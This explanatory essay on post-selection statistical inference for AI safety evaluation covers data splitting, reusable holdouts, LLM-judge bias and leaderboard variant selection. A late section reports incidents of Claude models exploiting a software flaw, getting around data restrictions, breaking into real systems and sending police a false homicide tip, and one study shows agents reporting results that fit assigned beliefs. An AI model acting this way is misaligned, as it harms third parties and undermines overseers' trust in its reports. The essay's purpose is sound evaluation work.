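*Sample splitting*, which the statistician David Cox analysed in 1975, needs no such mathematics. The analyst divides the observations at random into two parts, searches the first in any way, and tests the resulting claim on the second with an ordinary test. Because the parts are independent, the results of the search give no information about the random error in the second part, so ordinary intervals computed from that part have conditional coverage however the search was done.

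Splitting the data loses information. The z-score expected from a real effect grows with the square root of the number of observations, so testing on half the data divides it by √2. An effect that would average z = 3 on the full data averages 2.1 on half. The search is also less reliable because it too has only half the data. In the diabetes study, the split intervals were √2 times as wide as ordinary ones, even for effects so strong that selection hardly mattered.

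The result also depends on which observations land in which half. Drysdale (2023), in *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving*, calls this the "p-value lottery". Trying several splits and reporting the best one introduces selection again, so analysts should split the data only once, using a recorded random seed.

Splitting also requires independent observations, so paraphrases of one request belong in the same half. Otherwise, the search will use near-copies of the test data. Splitting doesn't work for some searches, such as when an evaluator groups transcripts into clusters and then asks whether the clusters differ on some measure. Clustering half of the transcripts doesn't label the other half, and assigning those labels requires looking at the data reserved for the test.

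### Getting more out of the data

Splitting discards the information left in the search half after selection. *Data carving*, proposed by Fithian and colleagues, searches one part of the data but tests on all of it, conditional on what the search part selected. Suppose a slice has truly become worse by enough to give an average z-score of 3 on the full data. The evaluator looks for slices with a z-score above 2 and tests each one at the 5% level, conditional on its selection. The table shows how often each method finds this slice and how often it both finds and confirms it. All three methods produce the same number of false alarms among unchanged slices.

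| Method | Finds the slice | Finds and confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Search and test all the data, conditionally | 84% | 48% |
| Split in half | 55% | 37% |
| Search half, then carve | 55% | 42% |

Carving always has at least as much power as splitting, but unlike splitting, it requires an exact selection rule for the search half. It also used to require slow simulation. For normal data and selection by linear inequalities, Drysdale made simulation unnecessary by showing that the carved estimate is a weighted sum of a normal variable and a truncated normal one. In a simulated regression with 150 variables and 100 observations, carving with 15% of the data kept out of the search had 16 percentage points more power than full conditioning at a moderate signal strength, and 37 points more than splitting. Keeping out another 10% added only 5 points. On the diabetes data, carving found S3 significant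 and full conditioning did not, so whether a borderline variable is found significant can depend on which valid method the analyst uses.

*Randomised selection* adds artificial noise to the results before choosing what to test, then runs the test on all the original data. If the evaluator had added noise with a standard deviation of one standard error before applying the cutoff of 2, and still selected the slice that scored 2.3, its p-value would be about 0.10 instead of 0.47. Passing a noisy cutoff is weaker evidence that the slice got lucky, so the test discounts its score less. However, the noise sometimes makes the search miss slices it would otherwise have caught. Neufeld and colleagues report that very little noise is enough to shorten the intervals drastically.

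*Data thinning* divides the information within each observation. For a normal estimate Y with mean μ and known variance σ², the analyst picks a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draws noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

Y_search = εY + ζ

Y_test = Y − Y_search = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The added noise cancels the covariance between the two parts, which makes them independent. The search part contains a fraction ε of the information about μ, and the test part contains the rest. This works even when each candidate has only one measurement and the sample cannot be split.

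Thinning also works for counts and several other kinds of data, but not for a single yes-or-no outcome. An evaluator who grades answers as harmful or harmless can still thin each slice's count by randomly dividing that slice's answers in a fixed proportion, which leaves some answers from every slice in the test part. *Data fission* is a looser version in which the two parts are dependent and the test accounts for what the search part revealed. It can handle yes-or-no outcomes, but the tests can be difficult to work out.

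Neufeld and colleagues show that all of these methods follow one recipe. The analyst forms a search set and a test set, which may overlap or be identical. The analyst then uses the search set to choose a question and tests it on the test set, conditioning on at least the fact that this question was chosen.

| Method | Search uses | Test uses | Needs the exact selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conditioning | all the data | all the data | yes |
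| Sample splitting | some observations | the other observations | no |
| Data carving | some observations | all the data | yes |
| Randomised selection | a noisy copy of the data | all the data | yes |
| Data thinning | part of each observation | an independent part | no |
| Data fission | part of each observation | a dependent part | no |

Information used to choose a question is not available for answering it. Under full conditioning, the amount left depends on the data and can be almost everything or almost nothing. Splitting and thinning let the analyst set the amount beforehand, so they waste information when the choice was obvious.

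### A simulated search for regions

A regression tree is a good test case because its regions are slices found by search. A tree might split prompts by length and then split the long ones by language, producing a slice nobody listed in advance. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 200 observations with 20 variables, three of which affected the outcome. They grew trees with two levels of splits and computed a 90% interval for the mean of each of the four regions. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of three signal strengths and measured how closely the regions matched the true ones.

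Every method except the ordinary interval reached 90% coverage at all three signal strengths. The methods differed in what they gave up:

- Full conditioning found the best regions, because the tree saw all the data. With a weak signal, its intervals were often extremely wide and sometimes infinite. As the signal grew, its typical interval became shorter than those from splitting or thinning.
- Splitting sometimes left a region with no test observations, so the data said nothing about its mean.
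- Thinning found regions about as good as those from splitting, and all its intervals were finite.
- Randomised selection gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning for regions of the same quality, and avoided the extreme widths of full conditioning.

The simulation somewhat favours the more elaborate methods. All of them except splitting need a known noise variance, and Neufeld and colleagues supplied the true one. They also generated normally distributed data, as the theory assumes.

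In their second example, which used real data on gene activity in single cells, they took 1,000 cells of a single type, let an algorithm sort them into two clusters, and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters. There should have been few real differences, if any. Thinning brought the p-values closer to uniform than the ordinary test did, but they were still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distribution and the two parts were therefore not independent. An evaluator who splits the data by prompt does not need to assume such a distribution.

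### Using one holdout many times

A holdout provides a valid test of one claim. In practice, a team that gets a disappointing result will adjust its probe or grader and try the same holdout again. After a few rounds, the team is using the holdout to choose its probe or grader, so the holdout no longer provides a valid test of the result.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, show how reusing a holdout set can mislead, with an experiment inspired by Freedman's. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 noise variables and a random label. An imaginary analyst looked for variables correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlations held up in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but only 50% accurate on fresh data, the same as guessing. Its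 holdout accuracy was inflated because the analyst had used the same holdout to choose the variables and to score the classifier.

Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*, which the analyst can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits any quantity that is an average of values between 0 and 1, such as a probe's accuracy. Then Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the holdout.
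2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the result held up.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout gave accurate estimates and prevented the false 63% accuracy result. When 20 of the variables had a weak real relationship with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

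The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a property originally designed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised algorithm has it if changing any single record barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr(output from S is in O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output from S′ is in O) + δ

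with small ε and δ. An analyst who sees only such outputs cannot learn much about the quirks of the particular sample, and so cannot fit a claim to them. This remains true however the analyst chooses the next question. The holdout size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided that few of them exhaust the budget, whereas fresh data for every question would require a size proportional to the number.

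Thresholdout is rather coarse for safety evaluation. The experiment used a threshold of 0.04, below what the proof requires, so its estimates could be off by four percentage points. That error is acceptable when measuring a probe's accuracy, but too large for detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the team's longer paper, contains a simpler idea that may suit a small evaluation team better. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits into k bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵏ different final claims, so the analyst can apply a Bonferroni correction for 2ᵏ claims. After ten yes-or-no answers, the correction is for 1,024 claims, and the final test needs p ≤ 0.00005.

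If most answers are "yes, that held up", the count is much smaller. An analyst who asks up to 100 questions and stops at the second "no" can see at most 5,051 different sequences of answers, so a threshold of about 0.00001 is enough. The correction is based on the number of possible answer sequences, so the analyst doesn't have to explain how they chose the questions. But nobody on the team may read the holdout transcripts, because a single transcript contains far more than ten bits.

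### Stable selection

*Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) uses related mathematics to correct confidence intervals. Suppose someone knows the selection method and the distribution of the data but has not seen the data, and guesses at random which candidate will be selected. The selection is *η-stable* if, with high probability, no candidate is more than e^η times as likely to be selected as to be guessed. If η is 0, the data do not influence the choice. For an η-stable selection, the analyst can use ordinary intervals with error level αe^(−η) in place of α. With η = 1, the interval for the selected candidate needs a nominal level of about 98% to guarantee 95% coverage.

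Analysts make a selection stable by adding noise. For the worst of 112 slices with η = 1, Zrnic and Jordan's formula gives an interval of about 2.6 standard errors on either side, compared with 3.5 for Bonferroni. But the largest of the 112 noise terms would typically exceed 30 standard errors, so a slice that had worsened by five standard errors would rarely be selected. The tradeoff is better with a larger η or when one slice is far worse than the rest. In their simulated choice among correlated features, stable selection found better features than data splitting did at the same interval width. It also works when observations are not independent and can't be split. Its main guarantee is unconditional.

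### When nobody can state the rule

The evaluator who scrolls through charts has no inequalities to describe the selection. *Inferactive data analysis* (Bi, Markovic and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial solution. The analyst records every question they check against the data, along with the answer, and conditions on those answers. In the slice example, the question was whether the z-score exceeded 2, and the answer was yes. The analyst doesn't have to say what they would have done if the answer had been no, which removes the difficulty with forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe.

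But each recorded answer uses up information. Bi and colleagues compare an expert who runs one established analysis with a student who tries everything taught in class. If both select the same variables, the student has conditioned on more and so has a weaker test. In the extreme case, an evaluator who has seen the exact rate for every slice has no information left for a test.

When an AI agent does the search, researchers can do something that is impossible with a person, which is to reset it and run it again. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reported results were significant. To correct such a p-value, they rerun the agent on random subsamples and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. By Bayes' rule, if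 p is uniformly distributed without selection,

Pr(p ≤ t | selected) = λt, where λ = Pr(selected | p ≤ t) / Pr(selected)

The corrected p-value is therefore λ times the reported one. The evaluator with the cutoff always selects a slice with a z-score above 2.3 but selects only 2.3% of unchanged slices overall, so λ is about 44 and the corrected p-value is again 0.47.

In simulations, the correction brought the high false-positive rates down to near 5%. It doesn't rely on what the agents say about their own searches. This is an advantage because, on one real dataset, an agent that explicitly tried to restrain its search was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some agents corrected for multiple comparisons without being asked, but this did not help, because the data had also influenced which comparisons they counted.

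Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the agent's choices stabilize as the amount of data grows, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that nobody wrote or revised the prompt after seeing the data. Evaluation teams will often violate the last condition, because someone looks at the agent's first results and asks for something more specific. The method also needs many runs if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice.

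Reading the final report more carefully can't replace conditioning on the selection or holding data back. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about a question and had each fit 100 models to the same data and report one. The agents tended to report results that agreed with their assigned beliefs, even when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real effect. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts agreed for 78% of a sample of 40 reports.

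Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the share of plausible analyses that would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. A small m-value is a good reason to be suspicious of the claim, but a large one shows only that other analyses of the same data agree, which may be due to chance in the sample they share.

Splitting and thinning remain valid when the selection rule is unstated, provided the searcher never used the test part. But by the time someone notices a worrying pattern, they have often already looked at all the data. The remaining option is to fix the claim and then gather fresh data. Bi and colleagues call the resulting p-value "as uncontroversial as any p-value or hypothesis test may ever be". The new estimate is also free of the winner's curse.

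*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents analysing biological data can try many models quickly but have no direct access to new experiments. AI evaluators can usually collect new data by writing new prompts and running the model again. Before doing so, they need to fix the claim by writing down the slice, the grader, the comparison model and the sample size. If a team then tests five suspicious slices on the new data, it has to correct for five comparisons, however many slices it searched originally.

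The fresh sample usually needs to be larger than the original one. Suppose a slice shows a change with z = 2.3, but the true change is half the observed one. A repeat of the same size would be significant at the one-sided 5% level only 31% of the time, so a negative result would be only weak evidence against a real change. With four times as many prompts, the chance rises to 74%.

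## Searching an evaluation suite for a dangerous slice

Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 prompts into 200 slices of 50 and grades a model's answers. Assume for now that the slices don't overlap and the prompts are independent. The model's true rate of harmful answers is 4% in every slice, so no slice is more dangerous than another. The evaluator doesn't know this and looks for the worst slice.

### Two hundred slices with nothing to find

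The average slice has two harmful answers. The probability of exactly k in one slice is

Pr(k) = C(50, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 50. Adding up the terms from 7 to 50 gives 0.0036. A slice with 7 harmful answers therefore has an observed rate of 14%, three and a half times the average, and a p-value that most readers would find convincing. But the chance that at least one of the 200 slices reaches 7 is 1 − 0.9964²⁰⁰, or 51%. About half of all such suites contain an alarming slice.

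The Bonferroni threshold for 200 tests at the 5% level is 0.00025. The probability of eight or more harmful answers is 0.00078, which is above the threshold, and the probability of nine or more is 0.00015, which is below it. The correction therefore requires at least 9 harmful answers out of 50.

Now suppose one slice really is worse, with a true rate of 14%. It produces 7 harmful answers on average and reaches the corrected test's cutoff of 9 only 26% of the time. A cutoff of 7 would detect it 56% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in half of the suites where no slice is worse. With fifty prompts per slice, no cutoff can both detect such a slice reliably and keep false alarms rare.

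### What another 200 prompts decide

Suppose a slice has 7 harmful answers, and the evaluator tests 200 fresh prompts of the same kind. About 8 answers should be harmful if the true rate is 4%, and about 28 if it is 14%. Because the evaluator fixed this comparison before collecting the new data, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level is valid. It rejects the 4% rate if at least 14 answers are harmful. The chance of that is 3% if the true rate is 4%, 74% if it is 8%, and 99.9% if it is 14%.

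The new sample also gives an estimate that isn't biased by the search. If 26 of 200 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 9% to 18%. If 9 are harmful, it runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, which excludes 14% but still includes twice the average.

The second stage is so reliable that the evaluator can be much less strict in the first. The table compares three plans, each with at most a 5% chance of any false positive. In the last plan, the evaluator follows up every slice with at least 5 harmful answers, typically ten or eleven slices, and corrects the second test for the number followed up.

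| Plan | Total prompts | Chance of confirming a 14% slice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts per slice, Bonferroni | 10,000 | 26% |
| 60 prompts per slice, Bonferroni | 12,000 | 33% |
| 50 per slice, then 200 fresh prompts for each suspicious slice | about 12,000 | 84% |

The fresh prompts have to come from the same population as the old ones. If experienced red-teamers wrote the first 50 and a colleague writes the next 200 in an afternoon, the rate may fall only because the new prompts are milder.

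### Related prompts and repeated answers

Real suites break the assumption of independence in several ways, such as by including paraphrases of the same request. Suppose the 50 prompts in a slice are really 10 requests, each paraphrased five times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike. Two harmful requests then produce 10 harmful answers. With a true rate of 4%, that many or more occur in 5.8% of slices, so about 12 of the 200 slices would pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 9 by chance. The correction for 200 tests fails because each p-value was calculated as if the 50 prompts were independent.

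When paraphrases are similar but not identical in effect, the variance of a slice's rate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation between their grades. With five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and 50 prompts carry as much information as 17 independent ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated clusters of 8 to 24 related questions and found that standard errors that allow for clustering were 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones. It also cites earlier work that found ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks.

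Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar trap. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. If a model always answers 2 of the 50 prompts harmfully and never the other 48, an evaluator who grades 100 answers to each prompt has 5,000 grades but learns no more about how the model would treat other prompts that could have been written than from one answer to each.

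Overlap between slices is less of a threat to the error rate. A harmful answer to a Thai question about drugs counts in the Thai slice, the drugs slice and the slice for Thai questions about drugs. Bonferroni remains valid when slices overlap, but three flagged slices may all depend on the same few answers, so the number of flags is a poor guide to the amount of evidence.

### Errors that the judge repeats

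In most large evaluations, another language model grades the answers. Suppose 4% of the Thai answers are harmful, and this judge also marks 6% of the harmless ones as harmful but makes no other mistakes. The measured rate in Thai is then 9.8%. A fresh sample of 200 prompts protects against luck in the first sample, but it would still pass the confirmation test more than 93% of the time, because the judge makes the same mistakes again.

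A common safeguard is to check that the judge agrees with human graders on a small sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that good agreement doesn't make the judge's scores safe to analyse. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives in the simulations were most common when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement did lower the risk, but an agreement of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%. Agreement is not enough because it measures how often the judge errs overall, while a comparison between slices depends on whether the judge errs more in one of them. Given enough answers, even a small difference in bias becomes statistically significant.

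Arawjo demonstrates this on 860 student essays about four topics. Trained human raters found no significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six model judges agreed with the raters fairly well, at 0.66, but a standard test on the panel's scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. Correcting for multiple comparisons could not help because the judges' bias had created a real difference in the scores.

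The remedy is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses human grades on a random subset to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the subset

The standard error includes the uncertainty of both terms. When Arawjo applied the corrected test to the essays with 30 human grades per topic, the p-value rose to 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to hand-grade, the test gave a false alarm 5% of the time.

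Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition, or at least 6,000 for 200 slices. An evaluator will probably want to grade only the flagged slices by hand. At a 4% rate, 30 answers from a flagged slice contain only one or two harmful ones, so the correction will be rough. Rereading only the 7 answers the judge marked as harmful and striking out the mistakes is a good way to check whether the model did anything harmful. But it biases the comparison, because the judge's mistakes remain in the other 199 slices and inflate the average.

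### Metrics, thresholds and model versions

The evaluator may also have two harm metrics, three cutoffs for what counts as harmful and four model versions. That makes 24 ways to score each slice and 4,800 possible comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all of them requires 11 harmful answers out of 50 to flag a slice, and misses the 14% slice 92% of the time. A permutation test would be less strict because the 24 scores are highly correlated, but fixing the metric, cutoff and version beforehand loses much less power.

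Evaluators can also make fewer comparisons by testing only some pairs of systems, such as each new version against the previous one. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, offer this option in their testing software, but warn that users must order the systems before looking at any scores. If users sort the systems by score and then test neighbours, their choice of comparisons depends on the data.

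Ackerman and colleagues' software corrects for multiple comparisons by default, using a version of Holm's procedure with Zbyněk Šidák's slightly more lenient thresholds. They describe this version as valid under any dependence between tests, but in general that is true only of Holm's original procedure. The difference is tiny in practice. For 200 tests, the first threshold is 0.000256 instead of 0.00025.

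### Small samples and several models

Much statistical advice for AI evaluation is meant for thousands of questions, while a slice may have 50. Arawjo therefore simulated samples of fewer than 100 and built the results into *evalstats*, a software package that picks a suitable method for the data. The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, and nearly all the bootstrap intervals tested were too narrow. When two models were graded yes or no on the same prompts, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 prompts.

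For such paired grades, the package applies a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two grades differ. If the models are equally harmful, each is equally likely to be the harmful one on such a prompt. When there are many p-values, Arawjo recommends corrections that use the dependence between tests, including a resampling method by Romano and Wolf, though only with 30 or more items.

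Arawjo tested the package on eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets. With 20 tickets, someone who picks the highest bar on a chart chooses a worse prompt 43% of the time. When all 28 pairs of prompts were compared, at least one of the corrected bootstrap intervals was wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the recommended intervals. But the recommended method could rule out even the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

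*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulates larger samples, with four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produce at least one false positive 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to 4%. An overall test of whether the four models differ at all, which treats each question as a block, gives a false positive 5% of the time.

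The paper then compares six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differ significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 after. One of the three is no longer significant under another reasonable statistical model, where its p-value is 0.0034 and the threshold is 0.0033, so a ranking that depends on such a small margin is hardly worth reporting.

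### Programs that look for bad slices

So far the evaluator has had a list of slices. In *slice discovery*, a program builds the slices itself by looking for groups of items on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) presents a method for finding fine-grained differences between language models. It explains that early slice-discovery programs relied on metadata, so they could only find slices defined by attributes that someone had already labelled. Later programs also search the representations that a network computes.

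*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reviews how these programs work. One of the first, SliceFinder, combines features into increasingly specific slices and controls its errors by *alpha-investing*. The program starts with a small amount of error probability, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. This suits a search whose length isn't known in advance. *Measurement Under Selection* requires a separate validation step for the many programs that propose slices after seeing the errors.

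In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to find groups of errors in toxicity classification with as little human labelling as possible. On several slices, their method needed only 2–10% of the available labels. They measured success by how well the method recovered slices that people had already defined. That is a good test of a search method, but it doesn't show whether a newly proposed slice is worse than average or only looks worse by chance, so proposed slices still need to be tested in the second stage.

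### Auditing every subgroup for fairness

Fairness auditors have the same problem with groups of people. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) points out that a classifier can look fair for each race and each gender separately while treating, say, black women very differently. Auditors therefore need to check combinations of attributes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one. The paper shows that auditing so many groups is still statistically feasible if there is enough data and the groups have a simple enough structure.

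Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, turn this into a practical method for *flagging* groups for which a model does unacceptably badly and *certifying* groups for which it does well enough. They consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate, so they control only the false discovery rate for flags but require that, with high probability, all certificates are correct.

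Cherian and Candès compute a p-value for each group and flag groups using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags. They prove that for yes-or-no outcomes and a known target rate, overlapping groups have a kind of positive dependence under which this limit still holds, at least in large samples. This covers harmful-or-harmless grades compared with a fixed rate such as 4%. The proof doesn't apply when the auditor has to estimate the target from the same data, but the share of false flags in their experiments stayed well below the 10% limit.

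They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. Earlier work had found a high rate among African-American defendants. They narrowed this to younger African-American defendants, and also flagged nearly every other group under 25.

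For certificates, they use the bootstrap to find how far off the worst estimate among all the groups is likely to be, and widen every bound accordingly. An auditor can then look up any group, even one chosen after seeing the results. Very small groups have noisy estimates that would make the bounds for all the other groups too wide, so the method rescales the errors to limit their influence. In simulations, the bounds were supposed to all hold at once 90% of the time, but they did so only 81–87% of the time with 100 to 400 total observations, and close to 90% with 1,600. This fits Arawjo's warning about the bootstrap, and it matters more for certificates because the error makes a model look safer than the data justify.

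### Publishing the best of many variants

Searching for bad slices exaggerates danger. Developers can also make a model look better than it is by testing many versions and publishing the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let a few developers test variants privately and publish only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

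To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is well within the site's error margins of around 20 points either way, but a developer could have withdrawn the lower score. Two different versions of another model scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

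The study also simulates the gain from more variants, but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Part of the simulated gain is real, because the variants differ in quality and a better one tends to get the highest score. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at a company that competes on the site, propose that the site publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

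Outsiders who suspect hidden variants don't know how many to correct for. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many a published lead could survive. Let z be the lead over a fixed competitor in standard errors, k the number of variants tested and r the correlation between their leads. If no variant is truly better than the competitor, the chance that the best one leads by more than z is at most

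1 − E[Φ((z − √r G) / √(1 − r))ᵏ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and G is a standard normal variable for the luck that all the variants share. If r is 0, this is the formula for k independent tests. If r is close to 1, the variants rise and fall together and testing more of them hardly matters. For each assumed correlation, Yang and Chen report the largest k for which the lead is still significant.

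The correlation is hard to guess. In one family of closely related models, the variants' answers had a correlation of 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but their leaderboard scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The score gave equal weight to a test of 14,042 questions and one of 1,319, so the smaller test contributed 91% of the noise. The same would happen with a safety score that averages slices of very different sizes.

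In the audit, Yang and Chen tested whether each of 394 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard was significantly better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the difference was not significant even in an ordinary test with no correction, so this result has little to do with selection.

If a developer trains 27 equally harmful variants and releases the one with the lowest measured harm rate, that measurement will understate the true rate by about 2 standard errors on average, assuming the variants' errors are independent. The expected understatement falls to 1.5 standard errors if the errors have a correlation of 0.46, and to 0.6 if the correlation is 0.90. The developer can remove this bias by retesting the chosen variant on fresh prompts.

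### System cards that score many behaviours

System cards are harder to classify because they mostly describe results and leave readers to select among them. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 introduced an alignment assessment covering a wide range of risks, and later cards score dozens of behaviours. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists destructive-action rates of 18–25% for that model and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one kind of coding test. It also lists much rarer behaviours, such as working around restrictions, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

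A reader who picks out the behaviour that rose most can correct for that choice only if the card gives the sample sizes and the number of behaviours scored. Large gaps, such as the one in destructive actions, would probably survive any correction if the samples are reasonably large, but small changes in rare behaviours probably would not.

### Showing that a behaviour can occur

Some of the most important safety findings need no p-value. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around data restrictions, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed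 to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

One genuine transcript of Claude Haiku 4.5 sending a false tip disproves the claim that it never does so, whether the investigators read ten transcripts or millions to find it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The case therefore shows that the model can send a false tip under those instructions, but not that it would ignore an explicit ban on forms.

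Claims about frequency, however, need a denominator. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later and much larger scan. Dividing incidents by transcripts would give a tiny and nearly meaningless rate, because the incidents happened in test environments that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model could reach real systems. The incidents are also not independent, since one model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs.

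Even when every run is counted, a single case gives only an imprecise estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval for its rate is 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower.

Showing that two models differ in a rare behaviour takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose both models have the same number of runs and the behaviour appears only in the first. If the models are equally prone to it, each case is equally likely to come from either, so k cases all in one model have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. Five cases to none gives 0.06, and six to none gives 0.03. If the evaluator searched 200 slices to find the difference, significance at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction requires thirteen to none.

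The two kinds of claim work well in sequence. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic presents case studies of misbehaving agents as "concrete anchor points" from which developers and evaluators can measure similar failures. An evaluator can use a single transcript to decide which slice to define and what to count. The evaluator then needs new runs to measure the slice's failure rate, because including the case that inspired the slice would inflate it.

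### When nothing is significant

A developer might report that no slice had a significantly raised rate of harmful answers after correction for multiple comparisons. In the invented suite, this result is likely even if one slice has a true rate of 14%. Adding 1,800 slices that nobody is worried about raises the Bonferroni cutoff to 10 harmful answers out of 50, and the chance of missing the bad slice rises from 74% to 85%. Strict correction protects readers from false alarms, but it also helps a developer who wants to avoid finding a problem.

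To get evidence that a slice is safe, the evaluator must test the null hypothesis that it is dangerous. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that no slice has a true rate of 14% or more, with at most a 5% chance of clearing any slice that does. With 50 prompts per slice, even a perfect score isn't enough to clear a slice, because a slice with a 14% rate produces no harmful answers with probability 0.0005, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. With 200 prompts per slice, a slice can have up to 11 harmful answers and still pass, and a slice with a true rate of 4% passes 89% of the time. That requires 40,000 prompts, four times as many as the original suite, and if all 200 slices had a true rate of 4%, about 22 would still fail.

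A developer with less data can publish upper limits instead. With zero harmful answers out of 50, the 95% upper limit on a slice's rate of harmful answers is 5.8% if the slice was chosen beforehand, and 15% if the limits for all 200 slices must hold at once. These limits are much less reassuring than "no significant difference", but they describe the evidence more accurately. They cover only the slices on the list and the harm that the judge can recognise.

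### Weighing false alarms against missed hazards

The evidence needed to act on a suspicious slice depends on how common bad slices are and on the downsides of acting. If one slice in 200 has a true rate of 14% and the rest have a rate of 4%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a slice with a particular count is bad.

| Harmful answers out of 50 | How many times likelier at 14% than at 4% | Probability that the slice is bad |
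|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 2% |
| 6 | 15 | 7% |
| 7 | 57 | 22% |
| 8 | 222 | 53% |
| 9 | 867 | 81% |

An evaluator should act when this probability, multiplied by the loss from missing a bad slice, exceeds the loss from acting. Running 200 more prompts takes little effort. If a miss is 100 times worse than that effort, the evaluator should follow up on any slice with a probability above 1%, which means every slice with 5 or more harmful answers. Delaying a release or retraining a model is far more disruptive. If the disruption is half as bad as a miss, the evaluator should wait for 8 harmful answers or, better, for the follow-up sample.

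The frequency of bad slices is a guess, and evaluators will disagree about it, but they can check how much it matters. If only one slice in 2,000 is bad, the probability that a slice with a count of 7 is bad is 3% instead of 22%. That still justifies a follow-up, but retraining would seem rash.

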